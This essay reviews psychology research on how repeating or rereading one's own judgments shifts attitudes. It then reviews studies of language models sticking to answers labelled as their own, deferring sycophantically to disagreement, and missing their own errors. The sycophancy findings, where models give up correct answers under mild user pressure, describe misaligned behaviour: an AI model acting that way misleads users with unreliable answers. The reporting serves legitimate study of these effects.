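Someone who rereads "my colleague is undermining me" may silently agree, which amounts to making the judgment again. *Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Extremity* (Downing, Judd and Brauer, 1992) tested whether repeating a judgment makes it more extreme. Earlier research by Martha Powell and Russell Fazio had found that stating an opinion several times made people quicker to state it but did not make the opinion more extreme. Downing and colleagues suspected that the rating scales had hidden a change, because someone who has just circled 7 out of 9 would remember the 7 and circle it again even if their opinion had become more extreme.

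In their first study, 150 students gave their opinions on issues such as capital punishment and nuclear power. Each issue came up once, three times, five times or not at all. Half the students answered on nine-point scales, and the other half picked one of two words, such as "good" or "bad". All the students then rated the issues on a 29-point scale, and the researchers measured how far each rating was from the middle.

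Students who had picked words gave more extreme ratings the more often they had answered before (p = 0.02). Students who had used the nine-point scales showed no such trend. The difference between the two trends was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), so the study is only suggestive evidence that the form of the earlier answers matters.

The first result may have arisen because students with no opinion on an issue, such as offshore drilling, still had to choose "good" or "bad" and then stuck to that side. Downing and colleagues therefore asked 61 other students to say aloud, in their own words, how they felt about each issue, and told them that having no strong feeling was fine. Their later ratings were on average 8.0 points from the middle, out of a possible 14, for issues they had not spoken about, 7.8 for issues they had spoken about once, 8.2 for three times and 9.1 for five times.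 So speaking about an issue once did not make ratings more extreme, and speaking about it five times moved them about one point further from the middle.

The spoken answers also seemed to become slightly more extreme and contain less explanation with repetition, though neither trend quite reached statistical significance. If these trends are real, people repeat the conclusion, drop the qualifications, and then base their rating on the shorter version.

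It is less clear that their opinions changed. Norris (2011), in *Real or Artifact?*, considers whether people misread an ambiguous scale and use its ends to show how confident they are. Someone who has stated a mild opinion five times may mark the end of the scale because she is very sure that she holds that opinion.

Downing and colleagues' third study tested memory for colours rather than opinions. Students saw Chinese characters in shades from pure red through purple to pure blue, and named the colour each time. Later they saw the characters in black and rated from memory how red or blue each had been. They gave more extreme ratings to characters they had seen more often. The researchers took this to mean that repetition strengthens the link between a thing and a simple label. But better memory could produce the same result without any exaggeration, because people remember a bright red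 character better after seeing it eight times than after three, and someone who can't remember a colour will sensibly guess something in the middle.

None of these students read their earlier answers. They had to produce an answer every time, whereas someone can reread an old entry without endorsing it. Even if rereading did make people's views more extreme, there would be several possible causes. Brauer et al. (1995) note that merely encountering a thing repeatedly or thinking about it at length can also have this effect.

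Still, the first study suggests that a diarist could try writing down how sure she is. "My colleague is undermining me" resembles the two-word answers, because it records what she believed but not how strongly. Adding "I'm about 60% sure" would make the entry more like a rating on a scale, and might keep her confidence at 60% when she reread it. Nobody in these studies kept a diary, so this is only a guess.

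### Trusting a record that is wrong

Researchers can separate the effect of a record from the effect of having written it by showing people a record of something they never said. Psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have done this with a method called choice blindness, in which they secretly swap a person's choice for another and see whether the person notices.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had people use a tablet to rate 12 political proposals, such as having the Swedish state take over schools from local councils, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each person. The software had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so that someone who had opposed a proposal now appeared to support it.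 People read each answer aloud and said what it meant, and half of them also had to explain why they held that view. Anyone who objected to an answer could change it on the spot.

People corrected only about half of the false answers, both in the first experiment (140 people) and in a repeat (232 people). They were more likely to correct an answer if they had been confident in it. In the second experiment, people who did well on a short test of careful reasoning also corrected more, but people who were more engaged in politics did not.

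Everyone rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. The fairest comparison is between all the altered answers and all the unaltered ones, because the software chose at random which answers to alter. After a few minutes, opinions on the altered items had moved about 12 or 13 points further towards the other side than opinions on the unaltered ones. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second.

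Nearly all of this change came from people who had accepted the false answer. By the second experiment's final survey, 47% of the accepted answers were still on the wrong side of the scale, compared with 17% of the unaltered answers. People who corrected a false answer hardly changed their views. But the change may not last this long for every kind of choice. Strandberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which false feedback about faces changed people's preferences for a short time, but not a week later.

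These people had never argued for the false answer or committed themselves to it before they saw it. Their views changed because they believed a record. This fits self-perception, since they apparently took their supposed behaviour as evidence of what they thought. Believing the record was also fairly reasonable. Survey software does not normally change people's answers, so someone who only vaguely recalls her view on school administration has good grounds to trust the tablet, as Barnett's detective has grounds to trust his diary.

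Giving reasons seemed to make the change larger. According to Strandberg and colleagues' combined estimates, people who accepted a false answer and only read it out had moved about 20 points a few minutes later and 10 points a week later. Those who also explained it had moved about 30 points after a few minutes and 20 after a week. At first sight, people seem to have persuaded themselves by explaining the answer, in addition to trusting the record.

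However, this comparison may be biased, because people who had to explain their answers corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered ones. The altered answers they accepted may have been on questions they cared about least, where their views would have been easy to change anyway. If we count every altered answer, whether or not the person noticed, explaining added only about 3 points in each experiment, and neither difference was significant. People who talked longer about an answer they had accepted also did not change more.

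The other two answers that each person went over were genuine, so reading them aloud is about as close as this research comes to rereading a true record of one's own judgment. Doing so did not make opinions stronger. In the first experiment, they moved about 1 point towards the middle within minutes and about 2 points within a week, whether or not people explained them. This is mildly reassuring for people who keep diaries. But random error in the first ratings would also pull later ones towards the middle, which could hide a small strengthening, and the researchers did not compare these answers with ones that people never saw again. People had also given their answers on a scale, which is the format least likely to produce drift if Downing and colleagues are right.

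### One's own argument under another name

A diary entry usually contains reasons as well as a conclusion. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, used the same trick to test how people judge their own reasons when they don't recognise them. In the first of two online experiments, 237 Americans solved five short logic puzzles, choosing one of five answers to each and writing an argument for it. They then saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their answer.

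On one puzzle, the software falsely reminded people that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's. About half later said they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. In a second experiment, with 174 people, the figure was 58%.

They also rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often than those for right ones, 66% versus 41% of the time in the first experiment and 69% versus 43% in the second. As a result, the share of correct answers on that puzzle rose from a little over 40% to a little over 60%.

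The second experiment also shows that people gained little from writing the arguments. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each puzzle, then wrote a justification and could change their answer as they did so. On the puzzle that the software would later manipulate, most kept their first answer, and those who were right were no more likely to keep it than those who were wrong. Having to give reasons therefore did not help people find their mistakes, although judging the same reasons later, when they thought a stranger had written them, did.

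This bears on the earlier open question of whether people are persuaded by their own arguments because they wrote them or because they chose reasons that suit them. Here people read their own arguments, unchanged and with reasons that had suited them, yet more than half of those who thought a stranger had written them were not convinced.

The software changed both the argument's apparent author and the answer assigned to each person, so the supposed stranger was disagreeing with them. Trouche and colleagues attribute the harsher judgment to this disagreement, since people generally examine an argument more closely when they dislike its conclusion. To reject the argument, people also had to stand by an answer they had never given, so they may have been trusting a false record, like the people in Strandberg and colleagues' survey. A further group who saw a stranger's name on their argument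 but kept their own answer would have shown how much the name matters.

The diarist rereads her entry under the conditions that produce the least criticism, because she knows she wrote it and probably still agrees with it. To test whether a missing invitation really supports her conclusion, she would do better to imagine that a friend had sent her the entry and that it was about the friend's colleague. Pretending may not work as well as it did in the experiment, where people truly believed that someone else had written the argument.

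### Does the change depend on remembering?

A diary could matter a great deal if people change only when they remember what they decided, because it reminds them, but it adds little if deciding changes them even when they later forget the decision. Researchers have studied this in people with amnesia, using choices instead of written judgments.

Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001), in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?*, tested 12 patients who could barely form new memories and 12 people of similar age without amnesia. Each person ranked 15 art prints from most to least liked. A few minutes later, the experimenter laid out two pairs, the prints the person had ranked 4th and 10th and those ranked 6th and 12th, and asked which pair the person would rather hang at home. After a distracting task, everyone ranked the prints again.

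On average, the prints in the chosen pair had moved up and those in the rejected pair had moved down, widening the gap between them by 2.3 places among the patients and 2.0 among the others. But when the patients correctly recognised a print from the two pairs, they could say whether they had chosen or rejected it only 44% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 91% for the others. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that people can change their attitudes to fit their behaviour without remembering the behaviour. They allowed that the patients may have changed their minds while choosing, when they still had the choice in mind.

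This result was influential, but it has a flaw that Chen and Risen described in 2010. Noisy first ratings make people seem to move towards what they chose, so the patients' rankings could have shifted this way even if none of them had changed their minds or remembered anything.

Lieberman and colleagues also had people rank a second set of prints twice without choosing between any of them. The gap between prints at the corresponding ranks barely changed, which rules out a general drift in the rankings. But this problem remains, because the distortion comes from sorting the prints by what people chose, and nobody chose between prints in the second set.

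The standard remedy is to have people rate everything twice and only then choose. Any movement towards the later choice must come from noise, since there has been no choice to affect the ratings. Researchers can then check whether the usual order of rating, choosing and rating again produces more movement. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, a review of the methods in this field, points out that the problem applies to the amnesia study, because people who have not yet chosen also have no memory of their choice, and their ratings can still appear to shift.

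*Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory* (Salti, El Karoui and colleagues, 2014) and *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory* (Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues, 2017), from the same group, both used this remedy. In the later study, 20 healthy adults rated possible holiday destinations, chose between similarly rated ones, rated them again, and then said which ones they had chosen. Their ratings moved towards their choices more than in the control order, but only for the pairs they remembered correctly.

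Chammat and colleagues then tested 12 patients with memory loss from early degenerative disease. As in the 2001 study, the patients' ratings moved strongly towards what they had chosen. But for forgotten pairs, the ratings moved no more than when patients rated everything twice before choosing. This is good evidence that the older result was at least partly an illusion.

It is harder to show that the change depends on memory, because the researchers could not randomly assign what people would remember. Someone who has come to like Greece more may assume that she chose it, and so count as having remembered. *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* reports that people who misremembered their first choice were much more likely to reverse it later, but misremembering may not have caused the reversal. They may have misremembered because they already preferred the other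 painting.

The patients' scores make this worry more serious. Patients counted as remembering a pair only if they were right about both destinations, which would happen 25% of the time by blind guessing. They were right about both 27% of the time. If people either remember a pair or guess, about nine in ten of the "remembered" pairs were lucky guesses, and it would be strange for a change that requires memory to appear in those pairs. To address this, Chammat and colleagues repeated the analysis, counting a pair only if patients also reported remembering it. The result held, but people may also feel surer that they chose something when they like it. These patients also had milder memory problems than many people with amnesia, so they are not a perfect match for Lieberman and colleagues' group.

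Chammat and colleagues also scanned people's brains while they gave their second ratings. The left hippocampus, a region involved in recalling events, was more active for the choices people later remembered, by more than the control order could explain. The researchers propose that preferences change when people have to judge again and recall what they chose, rather than when they choose.

If that is right, the timing of a rereading could matter. An entry the diarist has forgotten might affect her little until she rereads it just before deciding how to treat her colleague. The record would not have to be accurate to have this effect. People in Strandberg and colleagues' survey could not remember giving the false answers, because they never gave them, and Chammat and colleagues suggest that people in such experiments change because they later recall the false information itself.

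An experiment could settle much of this by having people with severe amnesia make a choice, then letting a randomly selected half read a note of what they chose before everyone judges the options again. Those who read the note would be in a similar position to an AI agent that opens its notes in a new session. If the change depends on recalling the choice, reading the note should produce it in people who would otherwise show none. If people change at the moment they choose, the note should add nothing.

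## Does a language model hold to an answer because it is its own?

Researchers can easily run a version of that experiment on a language model by asking it a question, deleting its answer from the conversation and asking again. The second attempt starts with no trace of the first. Deutsch and Gerard could not do this in 1955, because even the students who wrote nothing remembered which line they had picked.

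Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested whether a model holds to an answer because it is its own, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. They asked the model to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak, and then asked for a final answer. In half the trials they left the model's first answer in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx".

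The second message also included advice from a second, fictional language model. The adviser's answer matched the first answer, contradicted it, or was also replaced with "xx". The message stated the adviser's accuracy, which ranged from 50% (chance) to 100%. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each option's letter, rescaled to match how often it was right. They compared this with the confidence of an ideal reasoner who started from the model's initial confidence and updated it correctly on the advice. In the table, +0.21 means the model's final confidence in its first answer was 21 percentage points too high on average.

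| Adviser | Switched, answer hidden | Switched, answer shown | Confidence error, hidden | Confidence error, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no answer | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreed | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% | | |

(The other figures in the column imply the 12%.)

When the adviser gave no answer, the model never switched if its first answer was visible. This probably reduced its accuracy very little, since a fresh attempt would be right about as often as the first. Its mistake was to become more confident without new information, as the diarist does when she counts the same invitation twice.

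This is choice-supportive bias. The design avoids the problem Chen and Risen found in the human experiments, because noise in the first answers affects the hidden and shown trials equally.

A weakness is that "confidence" here is the probability of writing a particular letter, so the rise in confidence and the drop in switching are nearly the same result measured twice. A model might repeat a letter just because speakers in its training text usually stay consistent, without rating the answer as more likely to be true. Ruling this out would require asking the model how sure it is, which other researchers have since done.

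Three other models also switched less when their first answer was visible. With opposing advice, showing the answer cut switching from 73.8% to 39.2% in the larger Gemma 3 27B, and from 81.8% to 36.2% in OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. In GPT-4o, showing the answer cut switching from 35.2% to 0.7% when there was no advice, but only from 87.9% to 83.8% when the adviser disagreed. Kumaran and colleagues also tried a small DeepSeek model, but did not analyse it further because it switched more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

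### Copying, context or ownership?

A model could keep its first answer by copying it without processing the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time and its own answers 8.8% of the time, which rules out blind copying. But it could work out the right answer here with certainty. It might still rely on a visible answer when it is unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

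Another possible explanation is that models give more weight to text in the conversation than to facts they learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence was in the context too. The model still switched less often when its answer was visible, 17.2% of the time compared with 33.2% when it was hidden. Most of the original effect therefore remained, although the researchers describe its size in one place as no different from the original and in another as significantly smaller.

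Finally, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the first answer came from a different language model of similar size. The effect disappeared, and the model switched answers 31.3% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. They conclude that the model sticks to an answer only if the answer is its own.

The new prompt changed the answer's source, but it also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer. A sensible reader gives little weight to an answer from any source of unknown quality. In Luu and Stocker's experiment with tilted lines, people were biased by a category they had not chosen, but they had been told that it was always correct. The two results would be compatible if an answer's influence depends on how reliable it seems, and "you said this" makes it seem more reliable.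 A fairer test would describe both sources as equally accurate.

### Too quick to give way

The same models were also too easily swayed by disagreement. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to about 63%. A drop 2.6 times as large would leave it at about 36%, and it would switch answers.

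The model deferred even to an adviser no better than a coin toss, switching its answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 77%. An ideal reasoner would ignore such an adviser. When the adviser was 60% accurate, the model needed to be 92% sure before it would usually keep its answer, though anything above 60% should have been enough. When the adviser was 70% accurate, it needed to be 96% sure instead of just over 70%.

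People in the experiment with two batches of numbers did the opposite, giving more weight to new evidence that agreed with their first answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval makes models too deferential, or sycophantic. They add that this can't be the whole explanation, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement.

When a model can see its earlier answer and someone disagrees, seeing the answer raises its confidence too much and the disagreement lowers it too much. In Gemma 3 27B these two errors almost cancelled, leaving its confidence within one percentage point of the ideal on average. When its answer was hidden, its confidence was 34 points too low. So hiding a model's earlier answer to make it more open-minded could worsen its judgment if it is about to hear an objection.

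### Do newer models still do this?

Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview date from 2024 and early 2025. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Most of their questions asked whether the narrator of a short story had done something wrong. They first had each model judge every story 21 times in separate conversations to measure how often it gave each answer.

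Suppose a model calls an action acceptable in 90% of its attempts and wrong in the other 10%. If we take a conversation in which it said "wrong" and ask again, a model that ignored its earlier answer would say "acceptable" 90% of the time. Huang and Zhang pooled results from nine models and found that the models switched back only 42% as often as that, or about 38% of the time in this example. When the conversation contained just a one-line verdict, the models switched back 53% as often as they would have if they had ignored it. Some models were more likely to keep their answers in arithmetic. On the longest calculations, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed at most 1.1% of their answers, although fresh attempts would have produced a different answer 27% to 41% of the time.

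Newer models still tend to keep a visible answer, even an unusual one. This need not mean they are more confident in it. The researchers asked each model to "state your final answer", which could mean reporting a decision it had already made rather than making a new one. They also did not test whether the models would have kept an answer that came from someone else. Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before answering.

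Models now vary widely in how readily they give way to a user who disagrees. A user told each model something like "I've thought about it and I'm fairly confident this was wrong", always opposing the model's answer. This raised switching by 38 percentage points in GPT-5 mini and 26 in Sonnet 5, but had no effect on Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra changed only 2 of 24,000 first answers across all the conditions. The wording mattered too. When the user said only "I don't think your answer is right", switching barely changed in GPT-5 mini and Sonnet 5 but rose by 22 points in Claude Haiku 4.5.

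Switching answers is sometimes the right response. When users challenged its arithmetic, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, and it abandoned wrong answers far more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any new work, and when a user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's initial confidence predicts when it will abandon its answer under pressure. Kumaran and colleagues found that it did, as did *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), which tracked models through several rounds of persuasion. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), a study of debates between models, found almost no difference in confidence. Models that adopted another's answer without being persuaded by its reasoning had been 96.7% confident on average at the start, compared with 97.4% for those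 that kept their own. The disagreement may come from how researchers measure confidence. If models' stated confidence is about 97% on nearly every question, it can't predict much. Huang and Zhang instead measured how often a model's answers varied between attempts. They found that a user's mildly worded opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on questions where the answers varied most than on those where every attempt gave the same answer.

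### The same answer from a different speaker

A chat model's context labels each passage as coming from the user or from the model. If an answer is a single letter, only this label and the surrounding text can show that the model gave it. Researchers can therefore make the same answer appear to come from either one.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) placed an answer to a multiple-choice question in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The six open models they tested were more confident in the answer when it was in their own turn, by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 11 and 22 points.

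These models rated the answer's correctness rather than just repeating a letter, so this is better evidence that ownership raises confidence. It is also evidence against sycophancy as the main influence here, since a sycophantic model should favour the user's answer.

The effect on accuracy is harder to judge. The researchers planted each of the four options in turn, so three of every four answers were wrong, and the model would never have given many of them. Anyone whose answers are usually right can reasonably take an answer to be probably right because it is their own. These models were overconfident partly because the answers presented as theirs had been planted. The gap also appeared on maths problems without listed options, but there it was only 2 to 3 points for Gemma 3 27B.

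Models are also worse at correcting errors that seem to be their own. Tsui tested this in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) by presenting the same errors as either the model's output or someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports an average "blind spot" of 64.5% in 14 open models, which means they missed roughly two-thirds of the errors they could have corrected in outside text. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4%.

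In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) moved a wrong claim from the model's own thoughts to an outside source without changing a character. Explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject. In most of the maths tests, labelling the claim as a memory led to the most corrections, so models may treat a stored note somewhat differently from something they have just said.

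A model can miss its own error without being attached to its answer. Tsui found that adding the word "Wait" after the mistake often led the model to correct it. Models that had seen few examples of self-correction in training rarely used such words about their own errors, but did use them about other people's. They may simply have learned to continue their own text and comment on other people's.

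### When ownership unsettles an answer

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Flips?* that models can abandon a correct answer when reminded of their own earlier reasoning for a wrong one. Models loyal to their answers should not do this. The researchers told each of seven models to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, the model answered the question normally, and if it was right, they showed it that argument, either anonymously or with a note that the model had produced it in an earlier session.

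The note made all seven models more likely to abandon the correct answer, raising the average from 48.7% to 55.7%. GPT-5.1 went from 23.4% to 30.4%, and the small Qwen3.5-4B from 64.3% to 83.0%, while Gemma 4 26B moved by only one point. (How far models are moved by arguments they wrote themselves, whatever the label, is a separate question.)

This fits the idea that a model takes "you said this" as a sign that the text is reliable. If so, the label protects a first answer when nothing else is labelled as the model's own, but undermines that answer when an argument against it carries the label. Kumaran and colleagues similarly suggest that a visible answer may stand in for the evidence that produced it.

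The second case has a simpler explanation. A model that learns it once argued for a different option has a fair reason to be less sure of its current answer, because its answers to the question seem to vary. But the note didn't include the fact that the researchers had ordered the model to argue for a wrong answer. The models were in much the same position as the people in Strandberg and colleagues' survey who trusted a false record of their own views.

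## Do a language model's own arguments change its later answers?

When a model argues for something, its reasons stay in its context along with its conclusion and may affect what it says next. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Kernels of Selfhood* by running the old essay experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of students. They had it write about the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, and then rate him.

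Their first study used 150 conversations on the ChatGPT website in October 2024. The model wrote an essay in favour of Putin in 50 of them, against him in another 50, and about the normal distribution (the bell curve) in the rest. The researchers then presented the next task as unrelated, telling the model to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge. It rated his overall leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. Despite the instruction, it rated him higher after writing in favour of him than after writing against him.

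The second study, with 900 conversations, added a choice. Some prompts ordered an essay for or against Putin. Others said the model could freely choose which to write, but that the researchers already had more of one kind, so the other would be more useful. The table shows ratings in standard deviations above or below the average of all 900 conversations. Each d compares an essay about Putin with the essay on the normal distribution.

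| Essay | Rating, ordered | d, ordered | Rating, told it could choose | d, told it could choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 2.0 | 1.24 | 2.7 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.10 | – | 0.01 | – |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | 1.4 | −1.08 | 1.8 |

### How far did the ratings move?

These values of d are far larger than almost anything in research on people, and in Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* Lehr called the effects statistically "enormous". But d depends on the spread of ratings within each group. In a study of students, that spread reflects how much they disagree with one another, whereas in 150 conversations with one model it reflects only how much the model's answers vary between attempts, because ChatGPT picks its words partly at random. Developers can reduce this randomness. If doing so halved the spread without changing the averages, d would rise from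 2.0 to 4.0, even though the essay would have moved the ratings by the same amount.

Scale points are easier to compare. When GPT-4o could choose, it rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after an essay for him than after one against him, and his impact on Russia 2 points higher. If each essay accounted for half the gap, each moved the ratings by 0.75 to 1 point, or 13% to 17% of the scale's range. In the replication by Vaidis and colleagues, students who chose to write for higher tuition fees ended up 0.46 points above the comparison group on a nine-point scale, or about 6% of its range. So GPT-4o's ratings moved two or three times as far as the students' did, though its d was seven to ten times as large. The topics were also very different, since students have to pay tuition fees.

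Choice had an even smaller effect in scale points. The gap between the two essays was about three-quarters as wide when the researchers assigned them as when the model had a choice. If that also holds for the two questions above, choice widened the gap by about 0.4 or 0.5 points, which adds about 0.2 points to the effect of each essay.

The 150 conversations are also not equivalent to 150 participants. In pilot runs, the researchers noticed that ratings differed between days and between accounts, so in the first study they always collected one conversation of each kind together. The very small p-values mean that the result should recur with the same prompts and model, but they are much weaker evidence that it would recur with others. The researchers did, however, find the effect again with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, so it isn't limited to Putin.

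### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Lehr and colleagues considered a simple explanation for the results of their first study. A language model continues the text it is given, so after 600 words praising someone, it will probably produce more praise.

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study three times to test whether the effect depended on the model having written the essay. GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, and the user's message supplied it in others. The researchers ran one repeat on the ChatGPT website and another through OpenAI's interface for programmers. In the third, they put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with each part labelled as the user's or the model's. In all three repeats, the ratings followed the essay's slant, whoever had written it.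 The researchers conclude that this reflected the model's general sensitivity to context, not dissonance.

The tuition-fee experiment lacked this comparison. It counts against dissonance, because nobody has to reconcile their own opinion with an essay someone else wrote. It is compatible with ordinary persuasion, in which arguments influence whoever reads them.

A language model has no memory of writing an essay beyond the text in its context. If researchers paste an essay into the model's turn of a conversation, the model computes the same probabilities for its next words as if it had written the essay there itself, unless it would also have left reasoning in the context. So a model's authorship can matter only if the essay is labeled as the model's own, or if the model tends to write arguments that would sway it no matter who wrote them.

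The letter by Cummins and colleagues doesn't rule out either of these. An effect can appear no matter who wrote the essay and still be larger when the model wrote it, and the letter reports no test of that difference. Even equal effects wouldn't rule out an effect of ownership. A user who pastes in an essay praising Putin may seem to admire him, and a sycophantic model would then rate Putin higher. That could raise the rating as much as ownership does when the model writes the essay, which would hide the effect of ownership.

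Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had only ever described GPT-4o as mimicking human dissonance, and had said that this did not indicate sentience. They also offered new data that they say invalidate the letter's evidence. To establish that authorship matters, such data would have to show that the same essay changes GPT-4o's answers more when the model wrote it.

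### What did the offer of a choice do?

Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study, so they did not test the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues consider that effect the strongest sign of something humanlike. They argue that if the model were merely continuing a favourable text, it should make no difference whether the prompt offered a choice.

But the offer of a choice is also part of the text the model reads. In human writing, someone who chooses to praise a politician probably likes him more than someone whose boss demanded the praise. A model trained to continue such writing could learn this pattern, and would then rate the politician higher after a "chosen" essay than after a required one. This resembles self-perception but requires no self beyond the character in the conversation.

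The results are harder to explain with dissonance theory. It predicts a change when people argue against their own view, and GPT-4o could have disagreed with both essays only if its initial view was near the middle. Yet choice strengthened the effects of both essays almost equally, by 0.29 standard deviations for the favourable essay and 0.27 for the critical one, compared with the essay on the normal distribution.

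Choice may also have had an effect because GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had one. Lehr and colleagues had a different model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how favourable they were. Adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice, but Claude may have missed something in the essays that influenced GPT-4o. A more direct check would be to paste the essays written under free choice into conversations where the researchers had ordered an essay. If GPT-4o's ratings of Putin still depended on the instruction, differences between the essays could not be the reason.

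The exact wording may matter too. Cummins and colleagues point out that small, apparently arbitrary changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's output. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, gave models moral dilemmas and planted a position that the model did not favour, with a line such as "Note that your previous answer was X". In a test on 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o came to prefer the planted position 81% of the time. Removing "your" cut this to 13%, which makes sense if the model treats its own past answers as special. But removing only "Note that" also cut it to 24%, and those two words have no obvious connection to selfhood. Lehr and colleagues compared one way of offering a choice with one way of giving an order. They would need to try many versions of each to show that choice made the difference.

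Even if choice did make the difference, that probably wouldn't make GPT-4o humanlike. In the large replication, being free to refuse had no effect on students' opinions. Lehr and colleagues describe a shift without a choice as atypical of people, but the students showed one. Eddie Harmon-Jones, one of the paper's authors, is also one of the replication's critics. The model may have learned the textbook result. Mahzarin Banaji, one of the lead authors, says that introductory psychology courses routinely cover dissonance experiments, so GPT-4o's training text probably contained many descriptions of people who change their minds after choosing to write an essay. This is speculation, but it would explain why the model showed an effect of choice that thousands of students did not.

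GPT-4o may also be a poor guide to newer models. In their main experiment on labels, Wang and Koch planted a position and presented it as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer the position 91% of the time when it was labelled as the model's own, 44% when labelled as the user's and 17% when labelled as another AI's. The gap between the model's own label and the other AI's was 74 points for GPT-4o, but at most 27 for the five newer models and only 5 for GPT-5.4. The planted positions came without arguments, so the experiment doesn't show how an essay would affect these models. But if an essay moved GPT-4o partly because the model had apparently written it, the effect should be weaker in newer models.

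Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original answer to see whether the model would return to it. Seven of the eight models kept between 26% and 47% of the positions they had adopted. Among models that had adopted enough positions to compare, the label saying whose answer it was made no clear difference to how many they kept. The label might affect only whether a model adopts a position. But the comparison is not even, because a model that accepts a position from another AI may have already found it fairly attractive.

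### Debating, reading and doing research

Agents usually produce arguments during longer jobs in which they also read a great deal. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how several kinds of work changed models' answers. They asked each model for its view, gave it a task, and asked again with the task still in its context. They also gave it jobs in which it had to pick a tool and each option implied a view. For example, its choice of restaurant could imply a view on veganism.

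In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a moral dilemma or of whether to help with a risky request. In the persuasion task, one model tried for ten rounds to change the other's view. In the reading task, models read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure and then answered questions about political issues. In the research task, an agent looked for material on the same subjects and wrote its own report. The table shows the percentage of stated views that changed, then the percentage of tool choices that changed. The persuasion column covers attempts based on facts.

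| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

The model wrote none of the text in the reading task, so its own arguments cannot explain the changes. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated views, more than any model in the table. The models' stated views mostly moved towards the politics of what they had read.

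In the debates, each model wrote its own case and read its opponent's. Geng and colleagues chose questions on which the models tended to disagree. If each model defended the side it started on, GPT-5 switched sides more than half the time, despite having argued for its own. We would expect the opposite if a model's own arguments influenced it more than its opponent's did.

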